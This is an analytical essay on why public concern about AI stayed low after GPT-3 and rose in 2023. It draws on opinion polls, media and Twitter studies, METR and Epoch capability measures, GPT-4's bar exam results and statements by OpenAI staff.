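The same worry surfaced in April 2022, before ChatGPT. After a week of striking research papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, a LessWrong user estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become capable enough to be extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The user urged the effective altruism movement, which had long supported work on AI risk, to pull the "fire alarm" and asked which of its leaders would do it.

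The author soon narrowed the plan from mass public advocacy to persuading AI experts, and by 10 April had withdrawn the call for an alarm, though not the forecast. In the retraction, the author called the post a rash expression of exasperation at the week's news. The author explained that an alarm was unlikely to produce the calculated, concerted effort the problem needed, and that it was unclear whether AI built in this way could rapidly improve itself, which was the main danger that would have justified an alarm.

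Other users had raised similar objections. One pointed out that the post contained no plan, so the movement might use up its influence and achieve nothing. Another expected frightened governments to rush out poorly targeted policies. The author had claimed there was no risk of crying wolf, because the effects of AI would be obvious within a few years anyway. A critic answered that large effects on society are very different from a catastrophe. Some users did want to go public.

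This only partly resembles the smoke experiment, because the students hid their unease from one another, while the people on LessWrong stated theirs openly, often with percentages attached. Many of them doubted that telling everyone else would help. One thread can't establish what a whole movement thought, and this one took place two years after GPT-3 came out. But it suggests that specialists' alarm may have stayed within a small circle partly because some of them preferred to keep it there.

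### Why the alarm did not spread

There are no Pew figures for 2020, so the evidence that GPT-3 left most people unworried is indirect, such as the mild tone of the press and the recollection at Daily Nous. There are several plausible reasons why wider alarm did not develop.

The restrictions on access are the best documented of the possible causes. Interest rose between May and July 2020 as more people gained access to the same model, which is some evidence that the restrictions mattered. But it doesn't show whether wider access would have turned that interest into worry.

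GPT-3 was also hard to use well. Arram Sabeti, a developer and early tester, tried four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story and ran each five times. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), Sabeti warned that small changes to a prompt could radically change the quality of the output, and that a failure proved only that the prompt hadn't worked. Marcus and Davis found the same thing. When they described someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinking it, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." When they reworded the problem as a multiple-choice question with a long introduction, it correctly called the mixture safe. A beginner could easily have tried GPT-3 once and concluded that it was useless. Instruction tuning later reduced this problem. Because hardly any beginners could try GPT-3 in 2020, the problem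 probably mattered more after the waiting list ended.

Mistakes like these gave people an easy reason to dismiss the model. Tech Brew's examples included the claims that a pencil is heavier than a toaster and that there are "three bonks in a quoit". It is hard to say how often GPT-3 made such mistakes. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests, of which Marcus and Davis judged 71 to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They designed the questions to be difficult, left out those that AI Dungeon answered sensibly, and called the totals "essentially meaningless".

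Sabeti recalls in *The Generative Age* that most people who saw the first samples had the opposite reaction and thought they were a hoax, because they didn't believe an AI could have written them. Letting people type in their own questions would have dealt with that doubt, but it wouldn't have won over those who dismissed GPT-3 because it wrote badly. ChatGPT also made plenty of mistakes, so visible errors can't be enough to prevent alarm.

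Synced, Tech Brew, *Generation Text* and MIT Technology Review all quoted Altman's tweet, so it reached people, but whether it calmed anyone is conjecture. OpenAI's earlier warnings may also have calmed people. In 2019 the company at first held back GPT-2 for fear of abuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. ITPro still recalled the episode in June 2020, when it headlined its report on the API launch *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’*. People who remembered the first scare had some reason to discount a second, much as the Lemoine effect would predict.

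The pandemic is a more general rival explanation, but it is also conjecture. In the spring and summer of 2020 people were worried about infection, their jobs and closed schools, and were unlikely to worry about a text generator they couldn't use. Yet hundreds of outlets still covered GPT-3, and the Guardian's GPT-3 article was one of the most popular on its site.

The pandemic may well have muted the reaction to GPT-3 in its first summer, but it does little to explain the following two years. By the spring of 2022, many Western countries had lifted most of their restrictions, developers could use GPT-3 without waiting, and the stronger GPT-3.5 models had begun to appear, yet there was still no broad alarm. The war in Ukraine and rising prices had taken over much of the news by then and perhaps seemed more urgent, but the war and high prices continued into 2023, when public worry about AI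 rose anyway.

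## When did concern rise after ChatGPT, and by how much?

### The jump in the Pew polls

In the United States, nearly all of the measured rise in concern came between late December 2022 and the end of July 2023. Each year, the Pew Research Center asks people whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The figures below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, an analysis of its June 2026 survey.

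| Survey | More concerned than excited | Both equally | More excited than concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

The second survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release and found almost no change in concern. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* described people's views as "about the same" as in November 2021. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Pew Research Center, 2023). This difference could have hidden a small shift between the first two surveys, but it doesn't affect the jump that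 followed.

ChatGPT therefore didn't alarm the American public straight away. Many people may not have noticed it yet, as only 26% said in December that they had heard or read a lot about AI. Others may have tried it and enjoyed it.

By the start of August 2023, concern had risen by 14 points. More than 11,000 people answered each of the two surveys, so chance differences between the samples could explain only a point or two of the rise. The series has no reading in between, so the rise could have happened at any time over about 32 weeks. That period included ChatGPT's rapid spread, the trouble with Bing's chatbot, the release of GPT-4 and the main expert warnings. The Pew figures rule out an instant reaction to ChatGPT's launch, but they fit a delayed reaction to ChatGPT and a quick reaction to something in the spring equally well.

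The share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were mostly excited fell by 5. These are net changes, and individuals may have moved in any direction, but the simplest reading is that many people who already had mixed feelings became mostly concerned, which is a smaller change than going from calm to fear.

### Who became more concerned

Concern rose by similar amounts at every age. It went from 29% to 42% among adults under 30, and from about 45% to 61% among those aged 65 and over. In the two groups in between, it rose by 14 and 16 points. Older people were more concerned both before and after, and the gap between the generations stayed roughly the same. An explanation that applies mainly to students, or mainly to older people who had never used a chatbot, would not easily account for this pattern.

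Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* also breaks down responses by how much people had heard about AI. Among those who had heard a lot, concern rose from 31% to 47%, and the share who were mostly excited fell from 23% to 15%. Among those who had heard a little, concern rose by 19 points to 58%.

Concern rose among people with the same level of awareness of AI, so the increase wasn't simply due to more people learning about it. The share who had heard a lot about AI grew from 26% to 33%, but in both surveys this group was less concerned than those who had heard a little. If each group had kept its December level of concern and only the sizes of the groups had changed, the national figure would have fallen by about one point. What people heard in 2023 must therefore have been different or must have affected them differently.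 Some people may also have started following AI because they were worried about it.

### Worry about human survival before GPT-4

Unlike Pew, Monmouth University asked about extinction directly. In a telephone poll from 30 March to 2 April 2015, it asked 1,005 Americans how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44% were very or somewhat worried. When Monmouth asked 805 people the same question between 26 and 30 January 2023, 55% were. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%.

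The samples were small, so it is worth checking whether chance could explain the difference. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 points for 2023. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

The 11-point change is clearly larger. This calculation is a little too favourable, though, because the 2023 margin includes the extra uncertainty from weighting the sample and the 2015 margin does not. A simple random sample of 805 people would have a margin of about 3.5 points, so weighting made the 2023 margin about 1.65 times larger. If the same factor applied in 2015, that year's margin would be about 5.1 points and the combined margin about 7.7, which is still smaller than the rise. Worry about extinction almost certainly grew between the two polls, but the increase could be anywhere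 from about 3 to 19 points.

Other answers hardly changed. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, close to the 39% another pollster found when asking the same question in 1987. Between 2015 and 2023, the share who expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who expected them to hurt the quality of life went from 54% to 56%. By January 2023, Americans had become more willing to worry about extinction, but they were about as gloomy about AI's everyday effects as they had been for decades.

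Monmouth's two polls can't show how much of the 11-point rise was due to ChatGPT. By the end of January 2023, 60% of respondents had heard of products like it, but the polls were almost eight years apart, and in that time people had also lived through AlphaGo, GPT-3, the LaMDA affair, several years of growing news coverage and many films. Worry could have risen by a point or two a year, or jumped in the eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Polls from the years in between asked different questions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls later extended to cover 2023, reports that in 2017 Morning Consult found 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. That suggests worry was already high, but the result can't be compared directly with Monmouth's 44% and 55%.

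The January poll shows that a majority of Americans said they were worried about extinction six weeks before GPT-4 came out. The expert warnings that spring may have enlarged that majority, but they can't have created it. Whether it counts as "a clear rise before GPT-4" depends on how much of the increase was recent. Such a rise would be evidence against the idea that GPT-4 and the warnings caused the alarm.

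The age pattern is odd if ChatGPT caused the rise in concern. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of adults under 35 who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 45%, the biggest increase of any age group. But only 46% of adults under 35 were worried about extinction in 2023, compared with 61% of people aged 55 and over. People who followed AI news closely were also about as worried as those who didn't. The groups are small, so these differences are only suggestive.

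### Why the polls of 2023 do not form a trend

Pollsters took much more interest in AI from the spring of 2023. The table shows what several of them asked.

| Pollster | Month in 2023 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | January | How worried are you that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov | April | How concerned are people that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
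| Rethink Priorities | April | How much do people worry, day to day, about "the negative effects AI could have" on their lives or on society? | 28% a fair amount or more |
| Rethink Priorities | April | How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 10 years? | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May | Could AI's uncontrollable effects "be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future"? | 61% believed so |

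The Monmouth, YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos polls measured different things, so they are a poor guide to how fear of extinction changed. Read as a single trend, their results would mean that it fell by 9 points in the late winter and then rose by 15 in a month, which is very unlikely. Reuters/Ipsos asked what AI *could* do, and people can accept that something is possible without being worried about it. YouGov asked how concerned people were. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, pointed out that someone might call themselves "concerned" because they think extinction is likely, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because they feel anxious. It therefore asked separately about daily worry and about likelihood, and got much lower numbers for both.

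Even almost identical questions can get different results when different organisations ask them. In January, 55% of Monmouth's respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question in April and found 70% in favour. That 15-point gap is as large as the whole rise in the Pew series, and it might reflect a change in opinion, the switch from telephone to online interviews, or both. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents said AI would do more good than harm, compared with 48% of Rethink Priorities' respondents. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's mention of computers able to "think for themselves" had made people think of hostile machines.

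The breakdowns by age conflict as well. Older people were the most worried about extinction in Monmouth's telephone poll, but in YouGov's online poll of 7 to 11 April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about it, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. An age gap doesn't reverse in ten weeks, so at least one poll must have reached an unusual set of young or old people, or the questions must have meant different things to them.

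Individual polls are still useful, because the answer to a given question can be quite stable if the core of the question stays the same. YouGov first asked 20,810 adults its question after another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained that this had primed people to be afraid. For the second poll, YouGov removed the earlier questions, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. The result was again 46%.

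The second poll also gives context for the 46%. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned that nuclear weapons might end humanity, and the same share were concerned about a world war. A pandemic and climate change also ranked above AI. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before naming any cause, only 43% said they were concerned, so mentioning a specific danger seems to prompt people to report worry they otherwise wouldn't. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI.

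In this poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Young people were also much more concerned, and frequent users were presumably younger than average, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the gap came from using AI and how much from age.

A few pollsters repeated a question within 2023, which allows a fairer comparison. YouGov asked in late January and again in late May whether AI programs that generate text were good or bad for society. According to AI Impacts, the share who said "bad" fell from 36% to 34%, and the share who said "good" rose from 13% to 19%. Americans' opinion of programs like ChatGPT therefore improved slightly while their general concern about AI was probably growing. The new worry seems to have been about AI as a whole, or where it was heading, more than about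 the chatbot's writing.

Rethink Priorities repeated its question about daily worry in June, just after many experts had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. The share who worried a fair amount or more rose by about 3 points, which is barely more than chance would produce. If the statement frightened people, that fear hadn't yet become a daily worry.

### Outside the United States

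Concern rose internationally. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reports that 52% of people across 31 countries said in 2023 that products and services using AI made them nervous. In the 24 of these countries where Ipsos had asked the same question in December 2021, the average had risen by 12 points. Nervousness had increased in every one of them, according to Ipsos (2024). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) gives the increase as 13 points, probably because it compares the overall averages, although the later survey covered more countries. The 12-point figure is better because it compares the same countries.

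The Ipsos surveys were about 18 months apart, with the second in May and June 2023, so they can't show on their own whether the increase came before or after ChatGPT. But in the United States, Pew found almost no change during the first year of that period. If other countries followed a similar course, most of the new nervousness appeared within about six months of ChatGPT's release. Yet 54% of people also said AI products made them excited, so a good number must have been both nervous and excited.

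A Swiss study, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), found that the change extended to uses of AI that have little to do with chatbots. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 adults in January and February 2022 and about as many in July and August 2023. They asked whether it would be acceptable for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, including who gets a loan, who gets a job interview, whether to stop a patient's therapy and whether to release a prisoner. Before answering, people read a definition of AI, with instructions to think of existing systems and ignore science-fiction machines such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

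Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted humans to decide with no advice from an AI rose from 18% to 26%. Respondents were told to ignore Skynet, which makes these increases harder to attribute to fear of extinction. People seem to have become warier of ordinary uses of AI, most of which companies and courts had been trying out for years.

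In Switzerland, acceptance of AI fell among people without a university degree and stayed about the same among those with one. Women became significantly less accepting in five of the seven situations, but men did so only for the loan decision. The first Swiss survey, like the first Ipsos survey, took place many months before ChatGPT's release, and Baumann and colleagues claim only that the change is associated with the boom in generative AI.

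A question that the research organisation GovAI has asked more than once gives limited evidence of how opinion changed before the spring of 2023. In early results from the United States and Europe, listed by AI Impacts, 91% agreed in February 2023 that AI "requires careful management", up from 83% in 2018. The question is a poor measure of alarm, though, because the statement is mild and most people already agreed with it in 2018.

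### Attention moved first

Interest in AI rose much faster than concern. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) found that the weekly number of Twitter users posting about AI was steady until around December 2022 and then climbed rapidly. Google searches for AI rose in the same way. Pew's December survey, conducted as this rise began, found concern unchanged, so people began searching for AI and posting about it before they reported being more worried.

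News coverage grew for longer. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. They came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. Coverage rose tenfold during the six months after the release. The researchers used a program to label the situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a statement, and read samples themselves. They found that journalists increasingly linked AI with danger and risk, and that experts and political leaders took up more of the discussion.

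It is therefore plausible that the press spread alarm to people who had never used ChatGPT, but this evidence doesn't prove it. Ryazanov and colleagues did not try to establish that ChatGPT caused the change in language, and editors may have been responding to their readers' worries as much as creating them.

### The newspaper "AI anxiety index"

In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure the anxiety about AI that newspapers convey. They gathered 1,682 headlines about AI published between June 2022 and May 2023 in ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT to 1,409 in the six months after.

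Sanguinetti and Palomo used "AI anxiety" to mean the sense that AI is an alien force, independent of the people who build it, rather than negative feeling as such. They scored each headline on nine features, including whether AI performed the action, whether the verb normally describes humans, whether the headline mentioned a threat such as machines escaping control, and how often it referred to the future or to uncertainty. Headlines that named few real people, places or organisations also scored higher. Sanguinetti and Palomo then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to condense the nine features into three components, which they added up and converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

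The index rose by 10.6% after ChatGPT, but only in the regional papers, where it rose by 61%. In the national papers it fell by 6.8%. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI rushed to cover it and wrote about it less soberly.

The 61% probably overstates the change. The figures for the four regional papers discussed individually rose by between 16% and 59%, less than the figure for the group as a whole, probably because the mix of papers changed. Before ChatGPT, the Spanish paper *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the calmest headlines of all ten, supplied 79 regional headlines, while some of the others had barely covered AI. Its number of AI headlines then doubled, while the number grew almost 38-fold at the *Münchner Merkur* and 27-fold at the *Manchester Evening News*. This shift would have raised the average even if no paper had changed its style.

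The index may also be a poor measure of how readers felt. Several of the features it counts, such as question marks, personal pronouns and easy wording, are signs of clickbait on any subject. It began to fall in both groups of papers in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released and experts issued their first big warning. A simpler count of positive and negative headlines may be more informative. After ChatGPT, the negative share grew by 59% and the positive share shrank by 26%, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

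### Mostly good feeling on Twitter

Twitter posts showed little alarm about AI in early 2023. Miyazaki and colleagues analysed about three million English-language posts about ChatGPT, GPT-4, image generators and similar tools, from January 2019 to 26 March 2023. They used a language model to estimate the probabilities that each post was positive or negative, and took the difference as a score between −1 and 1. For each of 30 occupations, they then compared posts about these tools with posts about everything else.

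People in most occupations tweeted more positively about generative AI than about their usual subjects. Lawyers, who are normally rather negative on Twitter, were among the most enthusiastic. Illustrators were by far the most hostile, mainly because companies had trained image generators on artists' work without consent. Surprisingly, people in occupations that AI was more likely to affect tended to be more positive, although this may only mean they found the tools useful.

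The researchers also followed individuals, which the opinion polls above did not. They compared 3,000 users' posts about AI in the 60 days before and after each user first mentioned a generative AI tool. After that first mention, users posted about AI more often, but their tone didn't change. The tone of AI posts across Twitter did improve in early 2023, but mostly because cryptocurrency promoters had begun adding AI hashtags to their excited messages.

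The Twitter and Pew results don't necessarily conflict. People who post about a new chatbot choose to do so, often to show off something funny it wrote, while Pew also surveys people who would never mention it. A post can also be both admiring and uneasy, and the program would have to classify it as one or the other. The timing may also matter, because the Twitter data end in late March, less than two weeks after GPT-4 came out, and Pew ran its survey four months later. If the early enthusiasm was typical, much of the rise in concern must have come in the spring or summer. That would favour GPT-4 and the warnings over ChatGPT's launch as the trigger, but the evidence is weak because Twitter users are so unrepresentative.

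*Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) examined posts on the Chinese social media platform Weibo and found that the share of neutral posts about AI fell significantly after GPT-4's release. People had evidently formed stronger feelings about AI, though not necessarily fearful ones.

### After the summer of 2023

Concern in the United States then stopped rising. Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since August 2023, while AI systems improved greatly and far more people began using them.

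The overall figure stayed flat, but age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 dipped to 39% in 2024, then rose to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, only four points above the 43% that Pew found just after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 survey had only 3,488 respondents, so the figures for single age groups are less precise, but the direction has been the same for three surveys in a row.

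Jobs are a likely reason for the change among the young. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% by 2026. ChatGPT's launch can't easily explain this later rise among the young, which is separate from the 2023 jump that affected all ages alike.

A more frequent survey might have shown when in 2023 the jump happened. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a survey that asked Americans every week from 2020 whether they supported or opposed the development of AI, but Jones posted the last update on 29 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. In 82 weeks, average support never dropped below the midpoint of the scale. GPT-3 and the first of the GPT-3.5 models were already out by the last update, so this is some of the best evidence that neither caused a wave of public opposition.

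Jones resumed surveying in April 2024 with an automated system that questions 11 people a day. The new survey uses a different statement and a different scale, so the two series can't be joined. Support for further development rose slightly until about April 2025 and has fallen since, though average support was still positive in May 2026. The fall fits the growing concern among young adults in the Pew surveys, since about two-thirds of Jones's respondents were under 45.

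## How large was the jump in capability?

If people became alarmed in 2023 because AI had suddenly improved, measurements of the models' abilities should show a jump at about that time. Two sets of measurements go back far enough to check. One estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the other combines scores from many tests into a single number. Researchers produced both sets years later, so people who worried in 2023 weren't reacting to the numbers themselves.

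### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly from software work. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The longest take many hours.

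Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

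The table gives the results for OpenAI's models, as republished by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It also includes the group's own index, explained below. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds (4–15) | no score |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | no estimate | 104.6 (80.0–111.7) |
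| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds (14–59) | 118.6 (104.3–122.2) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–9.7) | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |

GPT-3's horizon was 9 seconds, GPT-3.5's was 36 seconds, and GPT-4's was about 322 seconds. GPT-3.5's horizon was therefore 4 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-4's was about 9 times as long as GPT-3.5's and 36 times as long as GPT-3's. The second increase took one year, compared with nearly two for the first.

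Neither step looks remarkable against the longer trend. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, they should have grown about 9-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and a little over 3-fold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was therefore below the trend, and GPT-4 made up the difference. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the trend implies about 30-fold growth, and the measured growth was 36-fold. The researchers fitted the trend partly to these models, so some agreement is unavoidable, but there is no sign of a break around ChatGPT.

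Kwa and colleagues measured the first two horizons on substitute models, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time METR wanted to test them. They used davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertised as performing equally well, and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out in September 2023, after GPT-4. If OpenAI had improved the substitute, the original GPT-3.5 had a horizon shorter than 36 seconds, and more of the progress came with GPT-4.

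The tasks also have a gap in length. The short ones take people up to 30 seconds and come from a set written for weak models, while the others take at least a minute and come from different collections. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jumped at the boundary between the two groups. GPT-3.5's estimated horizon falls almost exactly in the gap and GPT-4's is well beyond it, so the ninefold increase is measured across rather different kinds of work.

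GPT-4's step is still larger than GPT-3.5's after later revisions, but its size is less certain. METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks and cut its estimate of GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. It did not retest GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because they would have needed a different set-up for using tools. Dividing GPT-4's new figure by the older models' original figures gives a horizon about 6 times GPT-3.5's and 23 times GPT-3's, but this comparison is crude because the figures come from different sets of tasks.

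ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times behind the estimates in a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ratios between horizons would stay the same if every horizon shifted by the same factor, but if the error affected only the longer tasks, GPT-4's step could shrink from about 9-fold to about 4-fold, no bigger than the step before it.

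### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can measure progress over the whole period. Epoch AI points out that by the time GPT-5 came out in 2025, models scored close to 100% on most of the tests on which GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score. Those older tests could no longer be used to distinguish between such models, and GPT-3 would have scored close to zero on the harder tests that replaced them. The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models across the period by linking them through the tests they have in common, much as a chess rating can compare players who have never played each other.

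The index has no score for the original GPT-3. The nearest substitute is InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned model of the same size that OpenAI released in January 2022. The score rose by 14.0 points from InstructGPT to GPT-3.5 and by 7.2 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, whereas METR found that the second increase was larger. Starting from the original GPT-3 would probably widen the disagreement, since the untuned 2020 model would presumably have scored no higher than InstructGPT.

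The difference may arise because the two scales measure different abilities. METR's longer tasks require a model to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over many steps. Many of the tests in the index consist of separate questions, and a model can get much better at answering those before it can carry out a long piece of work.

Another reason may be noise. The intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap by about 8 points, more than the difference between the two scores. Those for InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 also overlap. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, because it had to accept models with as few as three test results. Its score for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is 121.9, almost four points below the March version. A 7-point step is hard to measure if two versions of one model can differ by that much.

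Another problem is that the scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how much better one is than another. A score of 125.8 is higher than 118.6, but that doesn't mean GPT-4 was 6% more capable, or that a 14-point step would feel twice as large to a user as a 7-point one.

### Why AlphaGo has no score

AlphaGo can't be placed on either scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. AlphaGo took a Go position and chose a move. It couldn't read those tasks, so its horizon would be about zero, which wouldn't reflect how impressive it was in 2016. The index needs results on tests for language models, and AlphaGo has none.

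One could measure time horizons for Go alone. AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol took about five hours, so it could arguably do hours of expert work there, compared with GPT-4's five minutes of software work seven years later. That doesn't show that AlphaGo was generally more capable. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

The size of AlphaGo's jump can only be measured against other Go programs or against what experts had expected. Compared with expectations, it was very large, since many specialists had thought a victory like AlphaGo's was at least ten years away. ChatGPT's builders, however, thought ChatGPT was a small step. So if expert surprise were what alarmed the public, the alarm in the West should have come in 2016.

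### Eight months without alarm

The date of GPT-3.5 matters more than its exact score for explaining the events of 2023. Epoch AI dates it to 15 March 2022, and METR's chart also places it in that month. ChatGPT came out eight and a half months later. So any jump in capability between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had already happened by the spring of 2022, and developers could pay to use the newer model.

American polls from that year show no matching rise in worry, so if the index is right, the public did not measurably react to the larger of its two steps.

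This is strong evidence against the idea that capability alone drives alarm. But hardly anyone outside the software industry had a chance to notice GPT-3.5, so the public's calm doesn't show how people would have reacted if they had known about it.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT further than the GPT-3.5 of March, but the extra training for conversation doesn't seem to have raised performance on standard tests. Neither scale includes the first ChatGPT. The index does include GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later chat model from the same family, whose November 2023 version scored 117.2, slightly below the original GPT-3.5.

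### The bar exam

The comparison most people heard about in 2023 used a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298. OpenAI reported this as a move from the bottom 10% of test takers to the top 10%, which sounds like a jump from very poor to excellent in a single year.

The top 10% figure overstated GPT-4's performance on the bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the figure was roughly right only when GPT-4 was compared with people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July and were retaking it, so they scored lower than test takers in general. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and only about the 15th on the essays.

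The correction changes GPT-4's rank but not the 85-point gap between the models. GPT-4's score of 298 is enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, while GPT-3.5's 213 isn't enough in any of them. So GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5 at this kind of test, but its score was closer to a middling new lawyer's than a brilliant one's. The correction came too late to affect the mood of 2023, when people had only the more dramatic ranking.

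The exam comparison is between GPT-4 and the family of models that ChatGPT already used. The improvement therefore came in March 2023, after millions of people had tried the chatbot, and none of this evidence shows that ChatGPT itself was a leap in capability.

### What the builders thought

The people who made ChatGPT did not regard it as a breakthrough in ability. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them that March for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the models' raw capabilities on standard benchmarks didn't "differ substantially", but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI had before, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

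Schulman and Leike seem to have been comparing ChatGPT with the models just before it, not with GPT-3 from 2020. Sam Altman did compare it with GPT-3, saying in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023) that the "incremental update" between the two "should have been predictable", and wondering why his own expectations had been wrong. He apparently meant that anyone who had followed GPT-3 could have predicted ChatGPT, so he was confused that it surprised people so much.

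Altman's word "incremental" is harder to defend than Schulman's statement. METR's estimates imply that time horizons quadrupled between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and instruction tuning had made the models much easier to use. But GPT-3.5 was below the long-run trend, so someone extrapolating from earlier progress would have expected at least that much improvement.

OpenAI's staff had another reason to be unimpressed. Greg Brockman, the company's president, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch. GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, looked terrible to them by comparison. They paid about 200 people to test the chatbot before its release and launched it partly to get their infrastructure ready for GPT-4. Brockman had expected GPT-4 to be the model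 that changed the world, and he called the popularity of GPT-3.5 "my prediction error".

This recollection dates from 2026, when Brockman was promoting a new model and knew how successful GPT-4 had been. But he was just as unenthusiastic about ChatGPT at the time. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes interview in which Brockman said that none of OpenAI's staff were "that enamored by it".

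The builders' testimony has some weight because companies usually have an incentive to exaggerate how new their products are. But OpenAI also had some reason to play ChatGPT down. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team hadn't considered the model a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Calling ChatGPT a great leap would have made it harder for OpenAI to justify releasing it with the same precautions as before.

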